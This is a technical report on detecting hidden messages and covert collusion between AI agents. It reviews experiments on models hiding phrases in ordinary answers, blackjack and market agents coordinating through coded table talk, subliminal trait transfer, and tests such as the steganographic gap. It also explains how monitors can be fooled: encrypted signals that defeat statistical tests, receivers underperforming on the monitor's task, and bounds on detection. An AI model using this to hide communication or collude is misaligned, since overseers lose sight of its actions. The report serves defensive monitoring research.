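When a receiver fails to recover a hidden message, either the sender or the receiver may have made the mistake. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) therefore examined the messages as well as the receiver's answers. They gave three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash) an everyday question, a private phrase of up to 20 characters, and one of six encoding rules, and told them to hide the phrase in a normal-looking answer. Each model wrote 400 answers per rule, for a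 total of 7,200. A second copy of the same model, which knew the rule but not the phrase, recovered the phrase from 4,821 of them, or 67%.

A program that checked for the assigned rules found the phrase in 3,331 texts. In 1,524 of these, the answer contained the coded string itself as a run of random-looking characters. A test for short bursts of high surprisal would probably detect such a string, although web addresses and file identifiers can look similar.

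Tailor and colleagues inspected the texts and found that some answers carried the phrase in patterns of word length or in the first letters of words, which the rules hadn't specified. Programs that looked for six such patterns recovered the phrase from another 706 texts, 675 of them written by Gemini. One of these answers, which includes the stilted sentence "Then the rival team bloc moved into force," carried a 12-character phrase in 96 words, or one hidden bit per word.

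To check for coincidences, the researchers paired 1,500 of the texts with the wrong phrases, and the programs found no matches. Phrases like these therefore probably match by chance less than 0.2% of the time.

The verifier was given the hidden phrase and searched for it in many possible decodings of each text, so none of these counts is a blind detection rate. A monitor without the phrase would have to decide which of many decoded strings, if any, meant something. The 1,500 control texts came from models that were hiding other phrases, so they don't show how often a text with no hidden message would appear to contain one.

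The results also depended heavily on which patterns the verifier covered. With the original checks, GPT had the highest share of verified messages, at 49.4%, and Gemini the lowest, at 42.8%. Adding the six patterns raised Gemini's share to 71.0%, but GPT's only to 49.8%. Even then, the verifier did not find 946 of the phrases that the receivers had recovered, about a fifth of all recoveries.

Knowing the assigned rule wasn't enough to read the unexpected patterns. On the same 158 texts with a word-length pattern, Gemini recovered 157 phrases, GPT 19 and Claude one. When Tailor and colleagues told the models what to extract and where, in a test of 72 texts covering all six patterns, Claude's recoveries rose from 5 to 57 and GPT's from 16 to 30.

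When asked only to extract the symbols, however, neither model got a fully correct sequence from any of the 12 word-length texts. A short program can count word lengths without error, so simple counts can be more reliable than a language model's reading of the text once a monitor knows which feature to check.

### Ratings from a blind monitor

Tailor and colleagues also showed a language model only the question and the answer, and had it rate how suspicious the answer looked on a scale from 0 to 10. They compared answers containing hidden phrases with ordinary answers from the same model to the same questions. They measured the *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen answer with a hidden phrase scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means that every answer with a hidden phrase scored higher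 than every ordinary one.

Detection of the word-length pattern in Gemini's answers had an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.72 for one of the first-letter patterns. Both patterns carried about one bit per word, so the amount of hidden information per word doesn't fully determine how detectable a signal is. The two groups of answers also responded to partly different questions, which may account for some of the gap.

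A second experiment covered six models and eight rules, and each model rated its own kind of output. In eight of the 48 combinations, the AUC was below 0.5, so answers meant to contain hidden messages usually looked less suspicious than ordinary answers. Some of these results are misleading. For example, GPT had an AUC of 0.25 under one rule, but it followed the rule correctly in only 4.5% of its answers, so most of them didn't contain the full message.

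Gemini's result is harder to dismiss under a rule that carried only four bits per answer. It hid the message correctly in all 400 answers, and the receiver recovered it every time. These answers had an average suspicion score of 0.47, compared with 2.47 for Gemini's ordinary answers, and the AUC was 0.28.

An alarm for unusually unsuspicious answers, similar to the lower limit on perplexity, would have ranked these pairs correctly 72% of the time. But the experiment didn't compare answers to the same questions, so the difference may partly reflect what the models were asked. The ratings are also a language model's judgments, not token statistics, and the 72% is an AUC, which doesn't give the false-positive rate at any alarm threshold.

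### A codebook of 32 symbols

Restricting what agents can send is another way to make their messages easier to monitor. In *Beyond Reward Suppression*, Liu (2026) required messages between two small neural networks to pass through a learned codebook of 32 symbols. The networks learned by trial and error to play a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal.

A small codebook makes frequency counts much less noisy. By the approximation given earlier, two samples of 500 symbols from an unchanged source would have an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of only about 0.02 bits. The monitor used this divergence to track changes in symbol use and treated a spike as a sign that the agents might be changing their code.

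The monitor also measured how far the numerical vectors behind the symbols had moved. Small observer networks predicted the receiving agent's action from the sender's symbols. If the agents earned high rewards while the observers predicted poorly, the monitor treated this as a sign of covert coordination. A high enough score led to penalties and eventually to a scrambled codebook.

Liu ran this system and an older one, which had a single observer and fixed thresholds, five times each. Over the last 1,000 rounds of every run, the observers' accuracy fell below 10% a total of 31 times with the new system and 45 times with the old one. In one run that the paper reports in detail, average accuracy rose from 0.858 to 0.938.

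This is weak evidence that tracking drift detects hidden signals. The figures measure the observers' accuracy, not how often the drift measure caught a known signal. Low accuracy could mean that the agents had a private code, or that an observer hadn't learned their symbols yet. The new system also averaged three observers at a time, which makes extreme values less common even if the agents behave the same way. And because the system penalised the agents during training, we can't tell from the experiment whether detection improved or the agents' behaviour changed.

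### Signals outside the training data

The clearest successes came when the senders had plenty of room to signal, the researchers already knew the scheme, and the classifiers had training examples from the same source as the test. A monitor of current agents may have none of these advantages.

The generated text in the classifier tests had average perplexities between 110 and 1,100, while the current models discussed earlier had roughly one to four effective choices per token. The two measures aren't identical, but the gap suggests that present-day agents have much less room to hide a signal, which also leaves a monitor less to detect.

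Bai and colleagues tested Llama on data that differed from its training data. Its performance barely changed when they trained it on arithmetic coding and tested it on ADG, or the reverse. Performance dropped considerably when the test text came from a different corpus, and was especially poor in transfers involving tweets.

They then trained a general detector on a mixture of datasets and tested it on movie reviews and news that it hadn't trained on. On the reviews, it detected 94% of the arithmetic-coded messages and 84% of the Huffman-coded ones, with a false-positive rate of 5%. On news, the detection rates fell to 74% and 67%, and the false-positive rate rose to 12%. Its accuracy on Huffman-coded news was 77%, compared with 79% for the best older classifier trained on that kind of text.

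The older classifiers detected Huffman-coded text most easily, but the general detector missed more of it than of the arithmetic-coded text. This may be because Huffman-coded text has unusually low perplexity. A detector that has learned to associate hidden messages with awkward writing will tend to miss a signal in very fluent text.

Another result raises doubts about what the classifiers learned. The general detector flagged 76% of movie reviews produced with Discop, a method designed to leave the generator's word probabilities unchanged. If Discop works as designed, its output has the same distribution as the generator's ordinary writing, so no test of the text alone can separate the two, and the detector must have picked up some other difference.

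The most likely explanation is that people wrote all the innocent examples, while GPT-2 wrote all the others. A classifier could therefore do well just by recognising machine-written text. This would also explain why switching between arithmetic coding and ADG made so little difference. Yan and colleagues describe comparing human sentences with generated ones as the usual way to evaluate detectors, so the problem isn't specific to this experiment.

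Models write every message between AI agents, so recognising machine-written text doesn't help to find hidden signals. A relevant test has to compare a model's signalling with its ordinary writing on the same tasks, as Tailor and colleagues did in their first blind test. That test's AUCs of 0.98 and 0.72 are therefore a better guide to monitoring agents than the classifiers' 90% accuracy, at least for models that have been told to hide something and do it clumsily.

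## Which hidden signals leave the statistics unchanged, and can the receiver's behaviour reveal them?

The models that Tailor and colleagues tested often revealed their hidden signals through clumsy wording. A sender can avoid this if it already has several ordinary messages to choose from and the receiver knows the hidden meaning of each.

### Ordinary remarks as signals

Suppose the data agent ends every reply by offering either to check the file again or to export it, and makes the two offers equally often. It then agrees with another agent that one offer means yes and the other means no. As long as yes and no are equally common, each reply carries one hidden bit while the token counts, entropy and perplexity stay the same.

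This works only if the answers happen to split about evenly between yes and no. If the answer were yes 90% of the time, about 18 of 20 replies would contain the same offer, and the chi-square score would be 12.8, well above the 1% threshold of 6.6 for two options. The choice must also fit the context. If the agent normally offers to export only large files, an offer to export a tiny one would stand out to a monitor that uses the sender's own probabilities.

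Some operators might have another model paraphrase each message before delivery. This disrupts codes that depend on exact wording, but an offer to export the file keeps its meaning when reworded. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites a theorem by Motwani and colleagues that paraphrasing can't remove information carried by the choice of meaning. It also cites experiments by Roger and Greenblatt in which paraphrasing limited their encoding schemes to about 3 bits per kilobyte of text, which is still enough to pick one of eight instructions.

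### The blackjack experiment

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Oxford experiment that used codes of this kind. Four AI agents played 40 games of blackjack, each lasting eight hands. In half of the games, two of the agents had instructions to cooperate secretly. One of them, the counter, tracked the cards to judge whether the remaining deck favoured the player. The other adjusted its bets according to the counter's remarks.

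Before each colluding game, the two agents used a private channel to agree on a new code. During the game, they could communicate only through public table talk. For example, according to the French technology site Clubic, an enthusiastic remark about the dealer's luck meant a bet of $250, and a complaint about the weather meant betting nothing.

Language models that read the table talk couldn't tell colluding games from honest ones unless they had seen a few examples of that type of code. When the examples came from a different task, in which committee members secretly steered a vote, Claude Sonnet identified only 11 of the 20 colluding games. Cullen says in Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* that Claude Sonnet 5, when told to look for suspicious behaviour, marked every game as collusion, so its detection and false-positive rates were both 100%.

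The experiment doesn't show that agents collude of their own accord, because the researchers told them to collude and gave them a private channel. The agents did devise the codes themselves. The monitors that failed were language models looking for anything suspicious, so their failure is only weak evidence about how well token counts would have done. Counts would have had very little data, though, because each code lasted only eight hands. Detectors that read the agents' activations separated the games almost perfectly, but they require access to the models' internals.

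### Traits passed on through training data

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that one model can pass a trait to another through data that never mentions the trait. They called this *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe the procedure and repeat it with other models and settings in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026).

The researchers tell a *teacher* model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter deletes every answer that is badly formatted or contains anything besides numbers and separators. They train a *student* model on the remaining answers and ask for its favourite animal. In some cases, the student names cats far more often than it did before this training, although the training data contained only numbers.

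A filter that looks for forbidden content can't stop a teacher model from passing a preference for cats to a student trained on its numbers, because no number in the data means "cat". But the instruction to love cats must shift some of the probabilities of the numbers the teacher writes. If the distribution were the same with and without the instruction, training on the numbers would affect the student the same way in both cases.

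Two follow-ups from 2025, which Nief and colleagues summarise, looked for that shift. Zur and colleagues suggested that some tokens are entangled, so that making "cat" more likely also makes certain unrelated tokens more likely. Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect to tokens where the teacher and the student would make different predictions. When they left those tokens out of training, the effect disappeared. A monitor could compare predictions in the same way if it had a copy of the teacher without the trait, but not if it had only the numbers.

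Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. They trained students with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones, whose number depends on the *rank*. For a love of wolves, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% before training to 50.4% at rank 32, but was only 1.0% at rank 2 and 10.3% at rank 512. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights and never appeared in Llama 3.1.

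The researchers couldn't check whether LoRA also explains the original results with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works. The paper's title therefore claims more than the evidence supports for those models.

The student's behaviour also depended on its system prompt. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers did so in only 12.9% when the researchers removed the prompt used in training. Tests of a newly trained agent for unwanted traits should therefore use the training prompt, and preferably several others.

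Subliminal learning requires the receiver to train on the messages. An agent that only reads them keeps the same weights, so the risk arises mainly when operators use one agent's output to train another.

### Do the messages predict what the receiver does?

Token statistics don't capture signals outside the text, such as the choice of tools or the timing of messages, although *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) notes that an outside monitor may still be able to observe them. Wherever the signal is, it helps the colluding agents only if it affects what the receiver does. A monitor can therefore test whether messages predict the receiver's actions without first decoding the signal.

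The usual measure is *mutual information*. For a feature of the message $M$, such as the choice between two words, and an action $A$, it is

$$I(M;A) = \sum_{m,a} p(m,a) \log_2 \frac{p(m,a)}{p(m)\,p(a)}$$

Here $p(m,a)$ is how often feature $m$ and action $a$ occur together, and $p(m)\,p(a)$ is how often they would occur together if they were independent. Mutual information is the relative entropy between these two distributions, so it is zero only when the feature and the action are independent.

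Suppose the data agent describes half of all files as "large" and the other half as "big". A second agent then starts work at once half the time and waits the other half. The table shows how often each combination of word and action occurs if the word is irrelevant and if it is a secret instruction.

| Word | Action | No code | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| large | starts | 25% | 50% |
| large | waits | 25% | 0% |
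| big | starts | 25% | 0% |
| big | waits | 25% | 50% |

Both words are equally common with or without the code, so counting them can't reveal it. The mutual information between the word and the receiver's action is zero without the code and 1 bit with it, because the word then determines which of two equally likely actions the receiver takes. If the receiver followed the code in only 80% of cases, the mutual information would fall to 0.28 bits.

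Honest messages should also predict actions, since agents usually send them to influence what other agents do. If the data agent reports that a file is empty, the second agent will probably not start work on it. A message may also predict an action because both agents are reacting to the same event. The monitor should therefore compare cases where the task and the open content of the message are the same, and test whether differences in wording still predict the action.

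### Matches that happen by chance

If the word has no influence, the second agent's action will match the supposed code in ten out of ten rounds with probability

$$\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{1{,}024}$$

or about 1 in 1,000. This would be strong evidence if the monitor had chosen the word in advance. But a monitor that doesn't know the code might search through word choices, punctuation, message lengths and many other features. If it checks 1,000 features, each equally likely to take either of two values, it should expect about one perfect match by chance. If the features are independent, there is a 62% chance of at least one.

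With ten more rounds, the expected number of perfect matches by chance across all 20 would be only about 0.001, even after a search through 1,000 features. Alternatively, the monitor could use the first ten rounds to find a promising feature and test only that feature on the next ten.

Using the complete text as the feature makes the problem worse. If every message in the log is different, each one occurs with exactly one action. The estimated mutual information then reaches its maximum, even if the receiver ignored every message. A permutation test would reveal this, because shuffling the actions would give the same maximum.

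The blackjack codes would be hard to find by searching for features. A feature with two values has a 1 in 256 chance of matching all eight bets by luck, so a search through 1,000 features would produce about four false matches per game. Each game has a new code, so the monitor can't rule out false matches by checking the same features in the next game.

But the monitor could compare the bets directly with the cards. If the second player bets more whenever the deck favours it, that relationship stays the same in every game, whatever words carry the signal. Rose and colleagues measured collusion by this correlation between the bets and the card count. Twenty games give 160 hands on which to test it.

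However, a player that counted cards for itself would bet the same way. Comparing only hands with the same card count wouldn't show whether the player is listening to the counter. If the counter's remarks follow the count exactly, they don't improve a prediction of the bet that already uses the count, either way. To find out, the monitor has to change a remark and see whether the bet changes.

### Changing the message

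Denamganaï tests for a hidden code by comparing two copies of the receiver. The *partner* knows the code, if there is one. The *outsider* is a fresh copy of the same model that gets the partner's role and the public history, but not its private instructions or notes. Each reads a logged message several times, then reads a paraphrase with the same meaning. If the wording carries a code, the paraphrase should change the partner's actions more than the outsider's.

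The test measures the change with *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the differences between the probabilities of each action:

$$\text{TV}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a |p(a) - q(a)|$$

For example, if a seller keeps its price in 90% of replays of the original and 20% of replays of the paraphrase, and otherwise lowers it, the distance is 0.7. The final score is the partner's average distance minus the outsider's, after a correction for random variation in each agent's replies.

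Each simulated market in the experiment had three sellers and three buyers. In some markets, the first letter of one seller's messages signalled to another seller whether to keep or lower its price. For each kind of market, Denamganaï ran ten markets and replayed 40 turns. The table compares the scores with the verdicts of Claude Haiku 5.5, which read every seller's messages and judged whether there was collusion.

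| Market | Partner minus outsider | Markets flagged by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 | 9 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, neutral messages | −0.01 | 10 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, intention stated openly | −0.10 | 10 of 10 |
| Shared bonus and secret code | 0.59 | 6 of 10 |

A fifth kind of market combined the secret code with an open statement. The score was 0.48 when the two agreed and 0.53 when they contradicted each other.

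Claude flagged honest markets more often than markets with the secret code, because sellers in the honest markets often talked openly about minimum prices. When it read only the messages from the seller who used the code in some markets, it reported no collusion in any of the 50 markets. Even a better reader couldn't have used that seller's messages alone to distinguish the markets with the code from those with neutral messages, because the same script produced the messages in both and their distribution was identical.

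In the markets with a shared bonus and neutral messages, the two sellers had a reason to collude but sent no hidden signal for the test to find. Rose and colleagues studied another case where text alone revealed little. Two agents had to accept or reject each other's work, but a software bug prevented them from sending enough information to check it. The researchers counted 229 of 480 rounds as collusive, but the agents stated the collusion explicitly in only two of those. The researchers don't know whether the other 227 reflected deliberate collusion or poor judgement.

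The outsider test worked well on a simple code that the researchers supplied. In a deployed system, reading the partner's own notes might have revealed the same code more quickly, because they mentioned it in all 40 turns sampled in the first experiment. The test would be weaker if copies of a model shared a convention, so Denamganaï suggests adding an outsider from another provider.

The paraphrase can't reveal a code based on meaning. A reworded complaint about the weather is still a complaint about the weather, so the blackjack partner would make the same bet. The monitor could instead replace the complaint with a different ordinary remark. If the partner's bets then changed but the outsider's didn't, the difference would be hard to explain without a code, because neither remark should matter to the game.

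In ordinary tasks, however, a change in a message's meaning often should change the receiver's behaviour. A partner may also trust the sender more than an outsider does, so a difference between how the partner and the outsider respond wouldn't necessarily show that the partner and sender share a code.

### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues proposed comparing how much a message helps the receiver with how much it helps the Sentinel, the trusted model without the code. A monitor can use this comparison to cover codes based on meaning as well.

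Mutual information is too broad a measure of hidden signals because it includes information that the receiver can't extract. An encrypted message may contain an escape plan, but a receiver without the key can't use it. Anwar and colleagues instead measure *usable information*, which is how much getting the message improves the best score a model can achieve.

Let $x$ be the task, $z$ the message, and $U$ the score. The receiver's gain is

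$$I_{\text{rec}} = U_{\text{rec}}(x, z) - U_{\text{rec}}(x)$$

and the Sentinel's gain, $I_{\text{sen}}$, has the same form. The *steganographic gap* is the difference between the two:

$$\Delta = I_{\text{rec}} - I_{\text{sen}}$$

Dividing by the receiver's gain gives the normalised gap:

$$\tilde{\Delta} = 1 - \frac{I_{\text{sen}}}{I_{\text{rec}}}$$

If a message raises the receiver's accuracy by 50 percentage points and the Sentinel's by 10, the gap is 40 points. The normalised gap is 0.8 because the Sentinel gains only a fifth as much as the receiver. It is zero when both gain equally and negative when the Sentinel gains more.

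In one experiment, models had to work out whether a coin showed heads or tails after a series of flips. Anwar and colleagues trained one model to reason normally, one to use two codewords for the sides of the coin, and one to use four. Other models then tried to answer from the written reasoning. In this test the same model acted as both sender and receiver.

| Receiver | Sentinel | Receiver's gain in accuracy | Normalised gap |
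|---|---|---|---|
| Four codewords | No codewords | 52 points | 0.92 |
| Two codewords | No codewords | 50 points | 0.70 |
| Four codewords | Two codewords | 52 points | 0.29 |
| No codewords | No codewords | 35 points | 0.01 |

The gap was also near zero when the receiver and the Sentinel were copies of the same codeword model. In the strongest case, a normalised gap of 0.92 means the Sentinel gained only about 4 percentage points from reasoning that gave the receiver a gain of 52.

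The second and third rows show why the Sentinel's abilities have to be measured. In both cases it lacked two of the codewords, but in the third row it had the other two, which probably helped it infer the missing ones.

### Encodings that anyone can read

Anwar and colleagues also tested a case where a model encoded information without hiding it from other models. They trained a model to summarise loan applications and then predict the decision from its summary alone. In the training data, lenders always rejected English applicants and accepted Welsh ones. They penalised the model for mentioning nationality, so it learned to write about English applicants in a negative tone and Welsh applicants in a positive one.

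The Sentinel was the original model, without this training. With the summaries, it predicted the loan decisions as accurately as the trained model, at 88%. The normalised gap was −1.00 because the Sentinel had started from a lower score and so gained more. When asked to name the applicant's nationality, neither model did better with the summaries, and the reported gap was 0.00.

The summaries therefore passed on a biased decision without producing a positive gap. This is the intended result, because the method looks for information that the Sentinel can't use, rather than for every harmful or indirect message. Anwar and colleagues add that Farquhar and colleagues' earlier study of a similar task found a shift to a private encoding after much more training, and that encoding did produce a positive gap.

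### When the test can mislead

The monitor must be able to replay the message to both models and observe their answers or actions safely. In the blackjack game, for example, it could ask both models to guess whether the deck favours the player. It would have to hide the dealt cards from them, because otherwise they could work out the answer without the table talk.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the task. In one test, Anwar and colleagues applied a simple letter cipher to written reasoning but left the numerals unchanged. The gap was near zero when the task was to solve a mathematics problem, because the Sentinel could still use the numbers, but large when the task was to find remarks showing that the model knew it was being tested. A monitor that used only the mathematics task would have missed those remarks.

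The steganographic gap depends on how much the hidden information helps with the task, so even a single bit can produce a large gap if it determines the right decision. This is an advantage over tests of the text, which generally need more data to find a signal with a low covert rate.

The prompts matter because the formula uses each model's best achievable score, which the monitor can only estimate. A poor prompt for the Sentinel makes an ordinary message look like a secret one, while a poor prompt for the receiver can hide a real code. In the coin-flip test, when the Sentinel had more time to reason about the codewords, it worked out their meaning more often and the gap shrank.

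The Sentinel must also be well matched to the receiver. A weaker Sentinel may fail to follow an honest technical message, which would create a positive gap. It may also gain more than the receiver because it had more to learn, as a small Sentinel did when Anwar and colleagues left the reasoning almost entirely readable. They recommend comparing several Sentinels of different abilities. If the gap remains with very capable ones, lack of ability is a less likely explanation.

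The gap can also depend on how closely the models are related. When Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher, Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 had smaller gaps than those based on the newer GPT-5. The researchers suggest that models from the same family might share some ability to read the cipher, or that stricter safeguards might have hindered the newer models.

A positive gap doesn't prove that the receiver used the signal in its normal work. Denamganaï points out that the gap measures what a model can extract when asked, while the outsider test measures whether the agent's own actions change. An operator could therefore use the gap to check whether a message contains information that only the receiver can use, and the outsider test to check whether the receiver acts on the message's wording.

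Both tests can miss a receiver that detects the test and behaves differently. A receiver could underperform on the monitor's task to make its gain look as small as the Sentinel's. Anwar and colleagues argue that this is difficult without information about which Sentinel the monitor is using, because how badly the receiver must perform depends on the Sentinel. Neither test would detect a receiver that saves an instruction and acts on it only after the test ends.

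## Can a sender stay within the expected distribution, and how much can it then say?

The data agent that ended its replies with one of two offers could hide answers without changing its token counts, but only because yes and no happened to be equally common. In theory, a sender can match the baseline exactly without that coincidence and still hide almost as many bits as the entropy of its ordinary messages. The requirements are hard to meet, and a sender that narrowly misses them leaves evidence that grows with every message.

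### Two definitions of an undetectable signal

In 1998, Christian Cachin proposed judging a hiding method by the relative entropy between normal traffic and traffic that carries a signal. As Yan and colleagues explain, the measure is $D(P_0 \,\|\, P_1)$, where $P_0$ is the baseline distribution and $P_1$ is the distribution of the sender's messages when it is signalling. This report gives it in nats. A method is *ε-secure* if the value is at most $\varepsilon$, and *perfectly secure* if it is zero. With perfect security, the two distributions are identical, so a monitor that has only the messages can do no better than guess.

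Both distributions cover everything the monitor reads, which could be one message or a year of traffic. Matching the frequencies of single tokens isn't enough, because the sender could still put the tokens in an unusual order, as in the earlier message that repeated ABACABAD. Wang and Moulin's *Perfectly Secure Steganography* calls matching only single-token frequencies order-1 security, and requires the distributions of the whole sequence to match.

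Cachin's definition assumes nothing about the monitor's computing power. Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, in *Provably Secure Steganography*, give a version for monitors that can do only a feasible amount of computation. They describe a game in which a warden questions a mystery source that is either signalling or behaving normally. The warden knows the hiding method, the normal distribution and all earlier messages, and even chooses the text to hide. It lacks only the secret key and the answer to whether the source is signalling. Its *advantage* is

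$$\big|\Pr(\text{alarm} \mid \text{signalling}) - \Pr(\text{alarm} \mid \text{normal})\big|$$

which is the gap between its detection rate and its false-positive rate. A method is secure in this sense if no feasible warden has more than a negligible advantage.

The warden chooses the hidden text because a real monitor may be able to guess what the agents want to say. If two agents are fixing an auction, for example, the hidden text is probably the name of a bidder. Under this definition, knowing that doesn't help the monitor detect the signal.

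Hopper and colleagues prove that such security is possible if and only if two conditions hold. First, *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, must exist. Cryptographers widely believe that they do. Second, the sender must be able to sample from normal traffic. This means producing messages that it might innocently have sent at that point in the conversation, though it doesn't have to know their probabilities.

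Their model of normal traffic takes history into account. If a computer normally numbers its data packets 1, 2, 3 and so on, a sender that used only odd numbers would stand out, even though each number is ordinary by itself. The model also covers actions and pauses, so it applies to an agent's tool calls and timing as well as its words.

The proofs assume the sender can draw several independent messages from exactly the same situation. Hopper and colleagues warn that a person may not be able to do this. A language model comes much closer to meeting this assumption, because software can run it many times on the same input.

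### Replacing a coin toss

Suppose the data agent normally calls a file "large" or "big" with equal probability, but now uses that choice to answer yes-or-no questions. If 90% of the answers are yes, using one word for yes and the other for no would make the first word nine times as common as the second.

Encryption removes this imbalance. A properly encrypted bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the answer is, so anyone without the key cannot distinguish it from a fair coin toss. If the agent replaces its toss with the encrypted bit, the two words remain equally common and their order shows no pattern, so a statistical test cannot detect the substitution.

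Ryabko and Ryabko (2008), in *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems*, point out that the key is needed only to make the payload look random. A monitor that knew which word stood for 0 and which for 1 could read the bits, but it couldn't distinguish an encrypted answer from the results of real coin tosses.

Encryption also defeats the earlier test that measures mutual information between the sender's word and the receiver's action. Without encryption, the word predicts the action, so the mutual information is above zero. With a fresh secret bit for every answer, "large" means yes half the time and no half the time, so the word and the action are statistically independent even if the receiver obeys every signal. The monitor can still test for a signal by changing the message. If it swaps "large" for "big", a receiver with the key decodes the opposite answer and may act differently, while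 an outsider without the key has no reason to.

### How many bits fit

Most of a model's choices are less even than a coin toss. If the data agent normally writes "has" nine times in ten and "contains" otherwise, it has to keep that ratio to stay within the expected distribution, so it can't hide a whole bit in every choice.

The limit follows from the definition of entropy. Suppose the sender hides $k$ random bits, $B$, in its traffic $X$, and a receiver with the key $K$ always recovers them. Then

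$$k = I(B; X \mid K) \;\leq\; H(X \mid K) \;\leq\; H(X)$$

The receiver can't learn more bits from the traffic than the traffic's entropy, $H(X)$. Since the sender matches the baseline, $H(X)$ is the entropy of normal traffic. The choice between "has" and "contains" has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so 10,000 such choices can hide at most about 4,700 bits.

Ryabko and Ryabko proved that a sender can approach this limit when each item from the source depends on at most a fixed number of earlier ones. As the sender works with longer blocks of items, the number of hidden bits per item approaches the source's entropy, while the distribution stays exactly the same. The sender needs to know how far back the dependence reaches, but not the probabilities.

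*Entropy utilisation* is the number of hidden bits divided by the total entropy of the language model's next-token distributions. Yan and colleagues report that a 2026 method reached almost 100% in experiments. The earlier range of 150 to 560 bits for a 500-token message is therefore an upper limit that an ideal sender could nearly reach.

These figures are averages over long stretches of text. A sender that has to get a fixed number of bits into every message faces a stricter limit, which Hopper and colleagues derive from min-entropy. If there are $2^k$ equally likely payloads, each visible message can stand for only one of them under a given key. No message can then appear more often than its payload does, so the most common message must satisfy

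$$p_{\max} \leq 2^{-k}$$

A single choice between "has" and "contains" can't guarantee one hidden bit, because the probability of "has" is 0.9, above the one-bit limit of 0.5. The sender needs at least seven such choices, which bring the probability of the most likely sequence, "has" every time, down to 0.48. An agent that answers "Done." 60% of the time can't guarantee one hidden bit per reply either.

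Ryabko and Ryabko also found that, for some very complicated sources, any perfectly secure method whose payload grows in proportion to the text is impractical because it needs a program whose length grows exponentially. They suspect that human writing is such a source. This limit offers little protection against a language model that imitates its own ordinary output, because the model is already a program of manageable size that produces that output.

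### What the sender needs

The table summarises Motwani and colleagues' lists of what two agents must share, and what the sender must be able to do, for each kind of security.

| | Secure against feasible computation | Exact matching |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents share | A way of encoding and decoding, the sampling temperature, and either public keys or a common generator of random-looking numbers | A way of encoding and decoding, the sampling temperature, and a one-time pad |
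| The sender can | Sample from its own distribution and encrypt | Sample from its own distribution, work out its own token probabilities, store the pad, and fit the payload to the probabilities |

A *one-time pad* is a random key, as long as the payload, that the agents use only once. If they reused it, the same answer could produce the same choice of words, and the monitor might notice the repetition even though each message looked normal.

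Identical copies of a model don't automatically share a secret. They may each work out the same convention, but so could a copy run by the monitor. To keep a secret from the monitor, the agents need information that it can't reproduce, such as an exchange that nobody logged.

The sender also needs to control its own sampling. In an ordinary deployment, the model only computes probabilities, and separate software draws the token. An attacker who has taken over the server controls that draw, but a model that only writes text doesn't, so it would have to imitate the calculation internally, which is much harder than following a simple code. Tools can make this easier because ordinary software can do the arithmetic.

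The sender must also know the baseline accurately. Suppose the operator has set the temperature to 0.5 but the sender believes it is 1. As in the earlier example of a wrongly logged temperature, the sender would then use "contains" more often than an honest agent does, however good its encryption.

Finally, the receiver must recover the exact tokens. Most methods in the survey by Yan and colleagues require both sides to run the same model and see its probabilities. Decoding can fail if the receiver's tokenizer divides "HAVING" differently from the sender's, or if a rounding difference changes a probability. The receiver also needs the sender's prompt, which in a system of agents may contain private instructions and tool call results. Sending the prompt separately would create another channel for the agents to protect.

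Yan and colleagues conclude that it remains difficult to combine an unchanged distribution, error-free recovery and low computation. Of the six methods they compare for dealing with mismatched tokens, only SyncPool always removes the errors and leaves the distribution unchanged. The computation it needs grows faster than the number of candidate tokens, and its capacity falls to zero if it uses the model's entire vocabulary.

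These difficulties matter most to a sender that tries to use nearly all the entropy in its text. To hide a single encrypted bit in a choice between two words, a sender needs a key it shares with the receiver and two words that really are equally likely. The receiver doesn't need the same model or tokenizer. Some newer methods also let the receiver decode without running the model, although Yan and colleagues say researchers have barely explored them.

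In their survey, Yan and colleagues also criticize current proofs for comparing hidden messages with text from a language model, because a human reader may still find the messages unnatural. This is a serious problem for a sender pretending to be a person. It is less serious between AI agents, where the monitor expects model-written text, so the model's own distribution is the right one to match.

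### When the match is imperfect

A small mismatch gives the monitor only a small advantage. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) uses a standard argument to show how small.

Any test amounts to a set $A$ of messages that trigger an alarm. The false-positive rate is $P_0(A)$ and the detection rate is $P_1(A)$. The difference between them is largest if the monitor flags every message that is more likely under signalling than under the baseline. For that set, the difference equals the total variation distance. No test can do better, so

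$$P_1(A) - P_0(A) \leq \text{TV}(P_0, P_1)$$

A result called Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance to $\sqrt{D/2}$, with $D$ in nats. For an ε-secure sender, this gives

$$\text{detection rate} \;\leq\; \text{false-positive rate} + \sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{2}}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.005$ nats, the last term is 0.05. A monitor with a 1% false-positive rate would therefore detect at most 6% of such messages. The limit applies to both a simple word count and the best possible classifier. It doesn't apply to a monitor that has extra evidence, such as the sender's seed or the receiver's reaction to a changed message.

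If the messages are independent, their relative entropies add up. A hundred messages with 0.005 nats each total 0.5 nats, and the detection rate can exceed the false-positive rate by up to 0.5. After 400 messages the total is 2 nats, and the formula no longer limits the detection rate.

As an example below the limit, suppose the data agent normally uses "large" and "big" equally often, but signalling raises the share of "large" to 55%. The relative entropy is then 0.005 nats per message. The table compares the general limit with the best a monitor could do in this case. The figures for 100 or more messages use a bell-curve approximation.

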